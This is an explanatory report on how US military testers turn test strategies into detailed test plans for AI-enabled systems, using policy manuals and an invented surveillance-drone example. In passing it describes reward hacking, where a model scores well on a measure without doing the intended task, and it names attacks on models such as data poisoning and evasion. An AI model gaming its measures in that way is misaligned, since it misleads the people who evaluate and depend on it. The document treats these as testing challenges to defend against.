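# Planning detailed tests for AI-enabled military systems

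## How military systems are tested and what AI changes

Armed forces use test and evaluation to find out what a new system can do before they rely on it. A test produces measurements, such as how far away a radar detected an aircraft, how often a gun jammed, or how long a crew took to respond. Evaluation means judging what those measurements mean for the people who will use the system. A senior official uses both to make the decision to field, which determines whether units receive the system, receive it with restrictions, or wait while engineers do more work on it.

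Programmes plan tests at two levels. A test strategy is a high-level document that sets out what a programme will evaluate, in which events and with what resources. A detailed test plan covers a single event or series of events and fixes the conditions, the number of trials, the measures, the data to collect and the analysis. Turning the strategy into a detailed plan has always taken judgement, and it takes much more when part of the system is an AI model that has learned its behaviour from examples. Such systems are no longer rare. The US Department of Defense (DOD), which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since 2025, had 378 reported uses of AI in February 2026. That figure comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of Congress. The best known of these uses, Maven, detects and identifies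 objects in imagery and video and points analysts to unusual activity.

### Developmental and operational testing

The United States divides military testing by purpose. Contractors and government testers do developmental testing while engineers are still building the system, to find faults and check the system against its technical specification and contract. Only the government does operational testing, in which typical users operate the system under realistic combat conditions to see whether it helps them accomplish missions. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) lists live-fire testing as a separate activity, in which the government examines how well a combat-ready system survives attack and how much damage it does. In the US Air Force, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), developmental testing at its most basic is about safety of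 flight, while operational testing is about tactics and operating concepts.

A system can pass developmental testing but fail operational testing. For example, a gun sight may meet its specified detection range but be useless to a gunner who has no time to look at it. Testers tend to find such problems late because programmes have traditionally run their initial operational test on units from the first small production batch. DOD policy also encourages integrated testing, in which developmental and operational testers share data and planning so that they find design faults earlier.

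Operational testers judge a system's effectiveness, suitability, survivability and, if it contributes to an attack, lethality. Effectiveness is the degree to which typical users accomplish their missions with the system in the environment where they would fight. Suitability is whether the system is reliable, maintainable, safe and usable with the training and supplies a unit will actually have. Survivability is the ability to avoid or withstand attack, including cyberattack, and still do the job. Lethality is the ability to destroy or disable a target.

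The same four headings apply to AI-enabled systems, but testers have more to examine under them. DOD's manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) governs operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Under effectiveness and suitability, it has testers check whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, including as it leaves the conditions it was built for, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour in time to react. For survivability, testers have to attack the model as well as the vehicle or network around it. They may corrupt the model's training data (data poisoning), feed it inputs crafted to deceive it (evasion), or try to extract information from it.

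### Who does what

The programme manager runs the acquisition. For an AI-enabled system, the manual also makes the manager responsible for giving operational testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, and for setting the criteria that will trigger new tests after fielding. The manager has to arrange this access because the developer, usually a contractor, builds and trains the model and may hold the data. The manual therefore has testers help shape the contract, so that the government can obtain such things as the model's architecture, its trained parameters and the settings used in training. If the contract leaves these out, the government may have to evaluate the system without being able to examine the model's internals.

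Each military department has an operational test agency that plans and conducts its operational tests. These agencies are the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force and the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center. For AI-enabled systems, they have the new duty of setting aside test data that the developer never sees.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is above them, with a Pentagon office that oversees operational and live-fire testing across the department. The director does not run the tests, but by law must approve the operational test plans of major defence programmes. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that workforce cuts in 2025 reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The office of Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessments (DTE&A), which reports to the under secretary for research and engineering,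 is the counterpart for developmental testing. Testers advise, but an acquisition official called the milestone decision authority decides whether a programme goes forward.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the department's work on AI assurance, issues guidance and best practices for testing AI, and helps build common tools, but the manual gives it no power to approve an individual programme's operational tests. In August 2025 the department moved CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering. On 13 November 2026, following a presidential order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage, it renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after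 Trump-ordered rebrand*, notes that the order changes no existing regulation. The testing documents discussed below all use the older name.

### Why a sample of tests was usually enough

Testers do not try a system in every condition it will meet. They test it in some conditions and infer how it will perform in the rest. For much military hardware, this inference is sound. Suppose a radar detects a certain aircraft 95% of the time at 20 kilometres and 85% of the time at 30. Testers could estimate a rate of about 90% at 25 kilometres without testing there. The returning signal weakens smoothly with distance, so the detection rate should not change abruptly between the two tested distances.

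More generally, suppose that performance changes by at most *L* for each unit of change in some condition, and that testers try the system at points a distance *d* apart. Any untested setting between two such points is then within *d*/2 of a tested one, so its performance differs from a known result by at most *L* × *d*/2, ignoring measurement error. For the radar, if *L* is one percentage point per kilometre and *d* is ten kilometres, the difference is at most five percentage points. When *L* is small and known, a few tests can cover a wide range of conditions. DTE&A's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* states that comprehensive testing of a system with a great many possible states is feasible only if testers can describe the performance envelope, because that allows them to interpolate between test points and extrapolate beyond them.

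This logic was already less reliable for ordinary software, because one wrong line of code can cause a failure at a single setting but not at the settings on either side. But engineers can read the code, trace which inputs lead to which branch and direct their tests accordingly. The same is true of older, rule-based AI. DOD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which DTE&A produced for government test teams, treats expert systems and similar programs as "just software", to which standard software testing applies. Machine learning is harder to test because developers do not write the procedure themselves. They show a model many examples and correct its wrong outputs, and the procedure develops through this training.

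### What learned models take away

Sensitivity to small changes in input is the most direct problem. DTE&A describes machine-learning systems as often showing "chaotic changes in response to small input variations", and adds that no underlying theory exists to predict them. In the terms used above, *L* may be very large and nobody knows its value. Models that take images as input pose a further difficulty. Distance to a target is a single scale, on which 25 kilometres lies between 20 and 30, but an image consists of many thousands of pixel values. Two images that look nearly identical to a person may not be close in any sense that affects the model's output.

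When testers of ordinary software could not reliably interpolate between test results, they could read the code. Learned models are too opaque for this. According to the guidebook, a computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and a large language model may have billions. Each parameter in a classical regression usually has a meaning that an analyst can state, such as the effect of range on accuracy, but the parameters of a learned model generally do not. A tester who finds a failure therefore often cannot tell what caused it or where else it will occur. The guidebook recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish properties of software, as a supplement to physical testing.

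The behaviour of a learned model also depends on its training data, in ways its designers may not have intended. If developers trained a model on desert imagery, a high score on more desert imagery is no evidence of how well it will work in snow. Testers must therefore examine the data as well as the system, and keep some of the data from the developer. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a slide briefing from February 2024, sets out what its staff had learned from supporting AI test programmes. It advises holding some data back for later when dividing it between training and testing, because "you will almost certainly get it wrong the first time".

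Randomness affects AI models in two ways. Training is partly random, so developers who train twice on the same data may end up with two different models. The DOD manual tells operational testers to take this into account. Some models, especially those that generate text, also choose their outputs partly at random, so a single trial shows only one of the answers the model might give to an input. An image detector with fixed parameters, by contrast, will usually give the same answer to the same picture however often a tester repeats the trial.

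A test result applies only to the version tested, and developers revise AI models often. Even without retraining, the manual warns, compressing a model or converting it to run on different hardware may affect how it performs, so the version on the aircraft may not behave like the version in the laboratory. The acquisition system was built around designs that eventually stopped changing. In June 2025, GAO found that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. In its December 2025 review, GAO also found that iterative testing was largely missing from the policies for the two acquisition pathways that account for most spending on weapon systems.

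Testers can still estimate a system's average performance by drawing test conditions at random from those it will meet in service. They can do this without assuming that performance varies smoothly across conditions, and the estimate is as good for a learned model as for a radar. With a learned model, however, they lose the justification for predicting how it will perform in a particular condition that nobody tested. That is a serious loss in war, because an enemy will look for the conditions in which the system fails, and next year's mix of conditions may not resemble the mix in the test.

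### CDAO's framework and the missing guide to test plans

CDAO's main answer to these problems is a set of test strategy frameworks dated April 2024, which CDAO (2024) announced on 20 May. They divide the work into four focus areas. Model testing examines the AI model and its data by themselves, including data integrity, bias and resilience. Systems integration testing checks whether the model works reliably and securely once engineers have connected it to the rest of the system. Human systems integration covers how far people trust the system, how much mental load it puts on them, and whether they can follow what it is doing. Operational testing has people and the system carry out representative missions together in a realistic environment against realistic adversaries. The division matters for planning because good results in one area do not guarantee good results in another; for example,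 a model can be accurate but connected to a data link that delivers its alerts too late.

The February 2024 briefing, which previewed the frameworks, also listed five characteristics of AI-enabled systems that create trouble for testers. The briefing gives them only as headings, but their meaning is fairly clear:

- *Complex decision making*: the system may make or support choices that have no single right answer, so testers have nothing simple to score it against.
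- *Black box algorithms*: testers cannot see why a model produced a given output, and so cannot easily predict when a failure will recur.
- *Gamification and reward hacking*: a model may find a way to score well on a measure without doing what the measure was supposed to capture.
- *Agile, iterative development*: the system keeps changing while testers work, and their results go out of date.
- *Overfitting to training data*: a model may do well on cases like those it learned from and badly on others.

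CDAO headed the list with the statement that these characteristics "can exacerbate preexisting challenges". DTE&A's guidebook goes further and calls traditional comprehensive testing "no longer feasible" for many AI components. They differ partly in emphasis, since testers of conventional systems also struggle with changing designs and badly chosen measures. But DTE&A's position is more accurate on interpolation, because the lack of a theory of how performance varies between test points is more than a worse version of an old difficulty.

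CDAO planned to follow the frameworks with four types of product for working-level testers, which it hoped would bring people with no expertise in AI to "an ~80-90% solution". Guidance on test strategies would teach the concepts and the concerns specific to AI. Guidance on test plans would explain existing techniques, develop new ones and, according to the April 2024 framework, offer "promising paths forward for unsolved challenges". Software repositories, small tools and how-to guides would help with common tasks. Lastly, CDAO intended to turn best practice into policy to give testers more leverage in negotiations with programmes.

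The strategy guidance was published, but no public version of the guidance on detailed test plans can be found. CDAO's web page on the subject, *Testing and Evaluation*, linked to the four strategy frameworks in July 2026 but not to a guide for test plans, and its list of publications, *Resources*, had no such guide in June 2026. A version may circulate inside the department, or may have come out since November 2026, when the office moved its public material to a new site. No reason for the gap has been made public. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that CDAO's division for responsible AI, whose tasks include test and evaluation, had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, but no published source links the vacancies to the missing guidance.

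Testing software is more developed than written guidance. CDAO has funded open libraries through its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability programme that let testers measure how well a model performs under simulated sensor noise or deliberate attack, or how similar two datasets are. As of the 2024 briefing, these tools covered only the model and focused initially on classifying images and detecting objects in them. The briefing listed the lack of tools for operationally realistic conditions among the department's main problems.

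A tester writing a test plan in late 2026 has to work from documents written for other purposes. DTE&A's guidebook has the fullest coverage of technique, but it is guidance for developmental testing, and the office's web page says that formally approved policy is "not yet available". The DOD manual is binding and lists what an operational test plan must contain, but it concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) until test procedures for them mature.

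## Turning a test strategy into a detailed test plan

No guide to test plans for AI has been published, so American testers have to build their plans from three policy documents that took effect on 9 December 2024. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets the rules for all operational and live-fire testing, and its *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024) covers test strategies. DoD Manual 5000.101, the manual on AI-enabled systems described above, adds requirements for AI to both the strategy and the plan. In *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, Jordan and Sparrow (2025) explained to testers that such manuals set out what programmes must do and leave the "how" to guidebooks.

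### What each document must settle

A test strategy is mainly an agreement about scope and money. The programme manager and the testers use it to settle which decisions the tests will support and who will provide the ranges, targets and crews. They have to start early because a first version goes into the request for proposals on which companies bid. They update it before each later acquisition decision. The strategy can be vague about events that are years away. Under Manual 5000.100, it may give the number of runs or only the process for working that number out.

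A detailed test plan has to be more definite than the strategy. The operational test agency writes one for each event, and Instruction 5000.98 requires it to cover at least the purpose of the test within the strategy; the schedule, location and resources; what data the team needs, why, and how it will collect them; and the test's limitations and their likely effect on the evaluation. If the programme is under DOT&E oversight, the team cannot start until the director has approved the plan, the strategy and the resources. Once testing has begun, the team must complete everything in the plan or get the director to agree to a change. If it loses required data, the test is incomplete unless the director waives the requirement.

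These rules make it harder for testers to change what they are testing after seeing early results. If a detector did badly at dusk on the first two evenings of a test, a team that could edit its own plan might move the remaining flights to midday and report a better average. A test lead who cannot reach the director's representatives in time may still go ahead with a changed event and inform the director afterwards. This loophole is probably necessary on a remote range.

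For AI-enabled systems, Manual 5000.101 adds eleven items to the strategy and eight to the plan. Some of the strategy items are "cards", short documents that describe a dataset or a model, including its intended use and known limits.

| Subject | The strategy must include | The plan must include |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Data cards; the process for building and maintaining the test datasets | How the training and validation data relate to the test data; which data are real and which synthetic |
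| Model | Model cards; accuracy, precision and recall; how testers will derive further measures for the mission | When, how and how often developers train the model, including during the test; a record of versions |
| Conditions | A simulation strategy that covers rare and dangerous conditions | Prioritised test cases for conditions that may push the system outside its expected limits |
| People | A strategy for evaluating the human-machine team | No separate item |
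| Risk, safety and ethics | Use of the risk assessments; a safety evaluation strategy; alignment with the department's five ethical principles | Compliance with the directive on autonomous weapons, where it applies |
| Change | Measures to evaluate again in service; a monitoring plan | How performance has changed since earlier tests; what to retest after training |
| Facilities | No separate item | The test infrastructure and its safe use; a record of any simulation used |

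Most of the eight items for the plan describe the state of the model and its data at the time of the test. A planner could satisfy all eight without stating how many times to fly the drone or what result would be good enough. The manual does tell operational test agencies to define criteria for test adequacy, and it gives two examples without setting a threshold for either: how much the test data differ from the training data, and how well the combinations of features in the data match those in the real operating environment.

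The statistical requirements are in the rules for strategies instead. Manual 5000.100 requires each event's factors and their levels, its sample size and, where appropriate, its power (the chance that the test will detect a real effect of a given size) and confidence. The manual confusingly gives factors, which the tester varies, as an example of "response variables", which in statistics are what the tester measures. A planner who copies that heading into a template may list weather conditions where the measures should be.

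Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, described an October 2026 GAO report in which officials acknowledged that AI projects sometimes depart from the ethical guidelines that the strategy must address. A paragraph on ethics in an approved strategy is therefore weak evidence that a programme follows them unless the detailed plan contains a test that could show a failure. For the principle "governable", one of the five, the test might check whether an operator can switch the AI off in time when it misbehaves.

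Neither manual had been revised or cancelled by July 2026, according to the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*. A department instruction issued that month on testing cyber capabilities still told programmes to follow Instruction 5000.98. But according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, the department replaced JCIDS, its system for setting requirements, in January 2026, so Manual 5000.100 refers planners to a process that no longer exists. More changes may follow, because GAO has recommended that test policy require testers to take part in acquisition strategies, test iteratively and keep seeking users' views. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, agreed in part with five and rejected one.

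The British Ministry of Defence's main rules on military AI, Joint Service Publication 936, date from November 2024 and cover a system's whole life, from planning to use. They treat testing as one source of evidence that an AI system is dependable, and they make a named senior officer in each major defence organisation responsible for ensuring that teams follow the rules. They are therefore closer to an American test strategy than to a detailed plan. British trials teams also have to work out for themselves which conditions to test and how often.

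### From mission objective to test point

The example used below, including its figures, is invented. A surveillance drone flies two-hour patrols ahead of an army brigade and sends video to a ground station. An AI model searches the video for armoured vehicles and alerts an analyst when it finds one. The analyst looks at the picture and either dismisses the alert or reports the vehicle to the brigade commander. The drone carries no weapons.

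The table lists nine steps for the drone, from its mission to a decision. The middle column shows where planners would normally settle each step under the American rules.

| Step | Where planners settle it | Invented drone example |
|---|---|---|
| Mission objective | Strategy | Warn the brigade of enemy armour early enough to act |
| Critical operational question | Strategy | Does a brigade with the drone learn of armoured vehicles in time to respond? |
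| Measures | Strategy; the plan adds scoring rules | Share of vehicles correctly reported to the commander within five minutes of coming into view; false reports per patrol; alerts per patrol |
| Data needed | Strategy in outline, plan in detail | True position of every vehicle; times of first view, alert, analyst's decision and commander's receipt; model version |
| Factors | Strategy in outline, plan in detail | Ground (open, wooded); deception (none, nets, decoys); light (day, dusk) |
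| Test points | Plan | 12 combinations, such as wooded ground, nets and dusk |
| Number of trials | Strategy estimates it to obtain funds; plan fixes it | 48 patrols, or four at each test point |
| Analysis | Plan | Share reported in time under each condition, with its uncertainty, compared with analysts who watch the video without AI alerts |
| Decision informed | Strategy | Field the drone, field it with restrictions, or return it for more work |

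The mission objective comes from the concept of employment, the document that describes how commanders intend to use the system. For systems with learned models, this document tends to change during development. Jordan and Sparrow note that repeatedly redesigning a machine-learning system can require repeated changes to the concept. If early tests showed that the drone's model failed in woodland, for example, the army might decide to use the drone only over open ground. That would remove half the test points, but the army would then have to decide who watches the woodland. The department's developmental testing guidebook therefore says that early tests should inform the people writing the concept as well as the engineers.

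A critical operational question is about whether people can do their job with the system. "Does the model detect tanks?" would be a poor question for the drone, because the model could detect the tanks and the commander could still learn of them too late. A good question also has a possible answer that would count against the system. Planners then look for measures with plausible values that would change the answer, because collecting any others wastes instruments and time.

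The measures determine what data testers need, and collecting that data is often what makes a test expensive. To calculate the share of vehicles the unit reported, testers have to know about the ones it missed, so they need a position recorder on every vehicle in the area. They also need to define in the detailed plan, before the first flight, when a vehicle "comes into view", because the five-minute clock starts then. A tank could count as in view when its gun barrel appears from behind a barn, or only when an experienced analyst could recognise it. Two teams with different rules could report quite different results from the same flight.

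Factors are the conditions that planners expect to affect the measures. Each combination of factor settings is a test point, so two kinds of ground, three kinds of deception and two kinds of light make 12 test points. Adding three kinds of weather and two altitudes would make 72, and flying four patrols at each would take 576 flight hours instead of 96. Planners have to leave something out, and the plan should list what they left out among its limitations.

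The number of trials depends on whether planners count vehicles or patrols. If each of the 48 patrols meets ten armoured vehicles, the unit has 480 chances to report a vehicle. But vehicles on the same patrol share the same light, flight path and analyst, so their results are likely to be similar. Suppose the unit reports 77% of the vehicles in time. If all 480 results were independent, the usual 95% margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. If the unit always reported either all the vehicles on a patrol or none of them, the test would contain only 48 independent results and the margin would be about 12 points. The actual margin is probably between the two. Planners need to choose the method of analysis before the test partly because it determines how many patrols they should fly.

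It usually helps to work backwards from the decision the tests will inform. An official choosing between fielding the drone everywhere and restricting it to open ground needs separate results for open and wooded ground rather than an overall average. If the official has already decided to field it everywhere and no result would change that, the team might do better to use its flights to find faults that engineers could fix.

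### Why a model score is not a mission measure

Developers commonly score a detector by its recall, which is the share of real targets it detects, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of other objects it wrongly marks as targets. A detector can score well on both and still produce mostly false alerts if real targets are rare. Suppose the drone's model has a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. On a typical patrol, it has to classify 2,000 objects, of which 10 are armoured vehicles and the rest are objects such as cars, tractors and sheds. On average, it raises correct alerts for 9.5 of the 10 armoured vehicles and false alerts for 1% of the other 1,990 objects, which is about 20. The analyst therefore receives about 29 alerts per patrol, and only about a third of them are right.

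The share of alerts that are right is the model's precision. If *p* is the share of objects that are targets, *r* the recall and *f* the false alarm rate, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

For the patrol, *p* is 0.005 and the precision is 32%. If testers had used a dataset of 1,000 armoured vehicles and 1,000 other objects, the same model would have produced 950 true alerts and 10 false ones, a precision of 99%. The precision differs only because targets are much rarer on patrol than in the dataset. A precision figure therefore means little unless the plan also states how common targets were in the test and how common planners expect them to be in service.

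Accuracy, the share of all objects that the model classifies correctly, is even more misleading here. The model would classify 99.0% of the objects on the patrol correctly, but a detector that never raised an alert would score 99.5%, because 1,990 of the 2,000 objects are not targets. Manual 5000.101 requires the strategy to include model metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, and to explain how planners will derive additional metrics for the mission. For a system that looks for rare objects, much of the useful work is in deriving those additional metrics.

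The numbers also depend on what testers count. In video, the same tractor may appear in hundreds of frames. If the 1% false alarm rate applied to each frame, and errors in different frames were independent, a tractor that stayed in view for 100 frames would have a 63% chance of causing at least one false alert. Errors in neighbouring frames are usually related, so the real figure would be lower, but testers could not calculate it from the 1% rate alone. The plan has to specify whether the team will score frames, objects or alerts.

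Whether one correct alert in three is acceptable depends on the rest of the system. Such a detector may be useful to an analyst who can dismiss a picture of a tractor in five seconds, but it would be dangerous if each alert automatically sent soldiers to investigate. To make nine alerts in ten correct on this patrol without losing recall, developers would have to reduce the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.05%. A planner who starts from the analyst's workload can find out whether that improvement is worth making.

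The mission measure also includes losses that occur after the model detects a vehicle. Suppose the model detects 95% of the vehicles, the analyst confirms 90% of those detections, and 90% of the confirmed reports reach the commander within five minutes. The share of vehicles reported in time is then 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 77%. Testers should still record the result of each step. If the final figure were 50%, they would want to know whether the model missed the vehicles, the analyst rejected them or the radio link delivered the reports late, because each problem would need a different remedy.

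### When a better score harms the mission

Measures become less reliable when developers have a reason to improve them. Suppose the drone contract includes a bonus for recall. The developer lowers the confidence score at which the model raises an alert, which increases recall from 95% to 99% and the false alarm rate from 1% to 4%. A patrol now produces about 10 true alerts and 80 false ones, and the analyst has time to examine only 30 of them, in the order they arrive. The developer earns the bonus, but the brigade now learns of about three vehicles per patrol on average, down from nine or ten when the analyst could examine every alert.

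Sorting the alerts by the model's confidence would recover some of the loss, if the confidence scores are a good guide to which alerts are right. A more general remedy is to pair measures so that improving one tends to worsen the other. The drone's plan could require the unit to report a minimum share of vehicles while receiving no more than 30 alerts per patrol. Lowering the threshold would then breach the alert limit.

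Measuring only mission results does not necessarily solve the problem. If testers scored crews on vehicles reported per flight hour, crews could raise their scores by flying over roads and open fields, where vehicles are easy to find, and might neglect the woods where the enemy is waiting. Fixing the routes in the test plan can prevent this during the test, but not after fielding if the army still judges its units by the same measure.

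Sometimes one version of the model does better on one measure and worse on another. One version might lead the unit to report 80% of vehicles with two false reports per patrol, and another 85% with six. If the commander responds to a report by sending a second drone to look, the extra false reports matter little. If the commander responds with artillery, the extra false reports may lead to the deaths of people who have nothing to do with the enemy. No statistical technique can settle which version is better, because that depends on how much harm the army will accept in exchange for more warnings. The people responsible for using the drone have to make that choice, and they should make it while writing the strategy. If they wait for the results, they may be tempted to choose whichever rule the system happens to pass.

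### Matching evidence to decisions

The strategy's main planning tool is the integrated decision support key, which is essentially a table. It lists each decision the programme will face, the measures and criteria that bear on it, and the tests or simulations that will supply the data. Manual 5000.100 distinguishes interim decisions during development, for which preliminary findings are enough, from decisions on fielding or full production, which need a final judgement. Updates after fielding form a third group. A key for the invented drone might begin like this:

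| Decision | What officials need to know | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Continue development | Can the model find armoured vehicles in the intended terrain? | Laboratory tests on recorded video; a few flights with early users |
| Field to the first brigade | Does the unit warn its commander in time? | The 48 patrols, plus earlier data that qualify |
| Release an updated model | Has anything become worse? | Repeats of selected tests; records from drones in service |

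The key also helps testers avoid collecting the same evidence twice. If the contractor has already flown the drone over camouflaged vehicles with soldiers at the controls, the operational test agency may be able to use the results. Instruction 5000.98 requires a formal scoring process for deciding which earlier data qualify, and another review if later changes to hardware or software may have affected them. The second review matters a great deal for AI, because each time the developer retrains the drone's model, the agency has to check whether the data from last spring's flights still apply to the version it is about to test. Even if the old model's detections no longer apply, records of vehicle positions and analysts' response times may still be useful.

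The risk-based level of test assessment is a separate exercise that helps planners decide how much independent testing they need for each decision and how much they can rely on earlier tests. The manual's factors include the system's complexity, the quality of the requirements, how closely earlier test environments resembled operations, and how serious a failure would be. A programme whose contractor tested only on sunny days with its own engineers would need more government testing than one that had involved soldiers from the start.

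### Deciding which functions deserve the most testing

The mission-based risk assessment identifies what could go wrong in the mission. Manual 5000.100 requires it to cover the unit using the system, the environment and the enemy, including threats specific to AI components. The manual's example uses system-theoretic process analysis, a safety engineering method that treats accidents as failures of control. The method suits AI-enabled systems because harm can occur even when every component works as designed.

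People using the method begin with the losses they want to prevent, then list the system's control actions and ask how each could lead to a loss. For the drone, one loss is that enemy armour surprises the brigade, and one control action is the analyst's report to the commander. The analyst could fail to report a vehicle, report one that isn't there, or report too late to help. The analyst could also stop reporting too soon, for example by ceasing to track a vehicle that had only paused behind a hill.

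The analysts then look for causes. A missing report might result from a model that does not recognise netted vehicles, an overloaded analyst, or an enemy who has learned which paint patterns the detector misses. Planners can derive a test from each cause. They give priority to causes that would seriously damage the mission, that are likely to occur or easy for an enemy to bring about, and that they have little evidence about. For example, they might check the drone's map display briefly but use many flights to test detection under camouflage.

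Suppose the drone's planners conclude that deception in woodland is the greatest danger. They could fly six patrols at each of the four test points that combine woodland with nets or decoys, and three at each of the other eight, instead of four at every point. The total would still be 48, but half the patrols would now test the drone against deception in woodland.

They would then have to correct the overall result. Say the unit reports 60% of vehicles in time under the four difficult conditions and 85% under the others, and the plain average over all test patrols is 72.5%. If planners expect only a fifth of real patrols to meet the difficult conditions, the expected average in service is 80%. They should take that proportion from the programme's mission profile, which estimates how often each type of use will occur. But an enemy who learns that the drone struggles with decoys in woodland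 will use more of them, so the 60% figure may matter more to a commander than either average.

Neither manual gives a rule for turning a level of risk into a number of trials, so two competent teams could reasonably divide the 48 patrols differently. The assessment also depends on people imagining how the system might fail, which is hard with a learned model whose failures may have no obvious cause. Planners should ideally keep a few patrols for conditions drawn at random from the mission profile, so that the test is not limited to dangers somebody has already thought of. The manual requires planners to update the assessment as tests and intelligence provide new information, so they can shift testing towards problems they did not expect.

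### How far software policy supports planners

Many AI programmes use the software acquisition pathway instead of the one used for a new tank or aircraft. It requires a programme to deliver a first working product within a year of committing funds, and to deliver new capabilities at least once a year after that. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether the pathway's policies give an AI programme enough direction to plan its work.

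They invented two programmes and took both through the pathway's planning phase on paper. One was an AI system that combines imagery, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator. The other was a conventional program that calculates fuel-efficient flight routes. It served as a comparison, because if policy was vague for both, the cause was probably not AI. For each of five concerns, they judged whether policy gave explicit, partial or no direction at the point where the programme had to write a document or make a decision.

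Of the five areas, they rated only testing as explicit for the AI programme. They rated data governance, cybersecurity and traceability, management after fielding, and human oversight as partial. Programmes had to write plans on these subjects, but policy did not specify, for example, how to check the quality of data labels or what drop in performance should trigger retraining. The existing rules were generally sufficient for the flight planner.

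Lugo and Davis gave testing a good mark only because they counted CDAO's supplementary guidance along with the pathway's core policies. The core policies contain little on setting acceptance criteria for a model with variable behaviour, so a programme office that did not know of the guidance could easily write a test strategy suited to ordinary software. "Explicit" here means that policy sets out what the strategy should address. A team could follow all of that policy and still have to work out its own test points and number of trials.

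The study has other limits. One analyst, the author with experience in defence acquisition, made all the ratings, so the study cannot show whether another expert would agree. Its collection of policies, from November 2025, also leaves out Manual 5000.101 and Instruction 5000.98. Including them would strengthen the case that binding policy addresses AI testing. It might also show better coverage of management after fielding, since Manual 5000.101 requires a monitoring plan and criteria for new tests. But the manual lets each programme choose those criteria, so a team could still make the mistake Lugo and Davis describe, treating a substantially changed model as a routine software update and skipping the tests that would have shown it had become worse.

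## Specifying acceptable behaviour under uncertainty

A detailed test plan has to define which results are acceptable, and official policy offers planners little guidance on this when a system's behaviour varies. For a radio or a set of brakes, planners can usually take the standard from the technical specification. An AI-enabled system may have no written standard, and for some tasks nobody could write a complete one in advance.

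### The test oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever lets a tester decide whether a behaviour was acceptable. *Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles* (2021) divides it into the information used to judge a behaviour and the procedure for judging it. For the invented surveillance drone, the information comes from position recorders on the vehicles. The procedure is a scoring rule, such as counting a report only if it reaches the commander within five minutes.

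Testers face the oracle problem when they lack either part. According to *Retromorphic Testing* (2023), a system would ideally come with a specification detailed enough for a computer to check every output. Without one, people have to judge the outputs by hand, which is slow and catches few faults. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) traces the problem to Weyuker's 1982 discussion of such "non-testable" systems. It is harder to solve for AI than for other software because, as *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) notes, many of the properties people want are difficult to state formally and require specialist knowledge.

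Some AI tasks have a good oracle, at least during a test. Testers know where the tanks are because they put them there, although nobody will have that information when the drone flies over enemy territory. Other tasks have no good oracle even during a test. Suppose the brigade also had an AI planner that recommended supply routes (another invented example). One route might be shorter and another better hidden, and experienced officers could justify either. The outcome would not show which choice was better, because a convoy can take the best available route and still drive into an ambush.

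Researchers have tried training models to act as oracles. Of the 22 studies that *Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles* reviewed, 12 had a model predict the correct output, but several used very simple tasks, such as classifying triangles. For a military system, testers would also have to test the oracle model itself.

### Three uncertainties that plans confuse

Random variation is the easiest uncertainty to reduce. If a system sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails under the same conditions, testers can run more trials and estimate its success rate more precisely.

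Repeating tests in the same conditions does little to reduce uncertainty about untested conditions. Two hundred flights over the same wood in June would give a precise success rate for that wood in June, but almost no information about how the drone performs in snow. Testers have to fly it in snow, or the army has to agree not to rely on it in snow.

People with the same data can still disagree about what counts as correct. Suppose the drone's model raises 60 alerts: 40 for working armoured vehicles, 12 for burnt-out wrecks and 8 for tractors. If wrecks count as false alerts, 67% of the alerts are correct. If they count as armoured vehicles, 87% are correct. More flights would make both figures more precise, but someone with authority would still have to decide whether the brigade wants alerts about wrecks.

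*Software Testing for Machine Learning* conflates two of these when it attributes the missing oracle to the randomness of machine learning. A detector with fixed parameters can give the same answer every time while testers still disagree about how it should classify the wrecks. A model whose answers to arithmetic questions vary randomly still has an oracle, because the correct answers are known. A planner who mistakes disagreement for random variation may pay for hundreds of trials when the testers needed to meet and agree on what counts as correct.

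### Success rates in stated conditions

A probabilistic requirement deals with random variation by setting a minimum success rate, the conditions in which the rate applies, and the confidence with which a test must demonstrate it. An example is "In woodland by day, the unit shall report at least 80% of armoured vehicles in time, demonstrated with 90% confidence."

The confidence level limits the risk of passing a bad system by luck. Suppose a test gives the unit 100 independent chances to report a vehicle. If the plan required 80 reports, a system with a true rate of 75% would pass about 15% of the time. To demonstrate 80% with 90% confidence, the unit has to report at least 86 vehicles, which a system with a true rate of exactly 80% would do only 8% of the time. The stricter rule would also fail a good system, with a true rate of 85%, more than half the time, so planners have to consider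 both errors when they work out how many trials the requirement implies.

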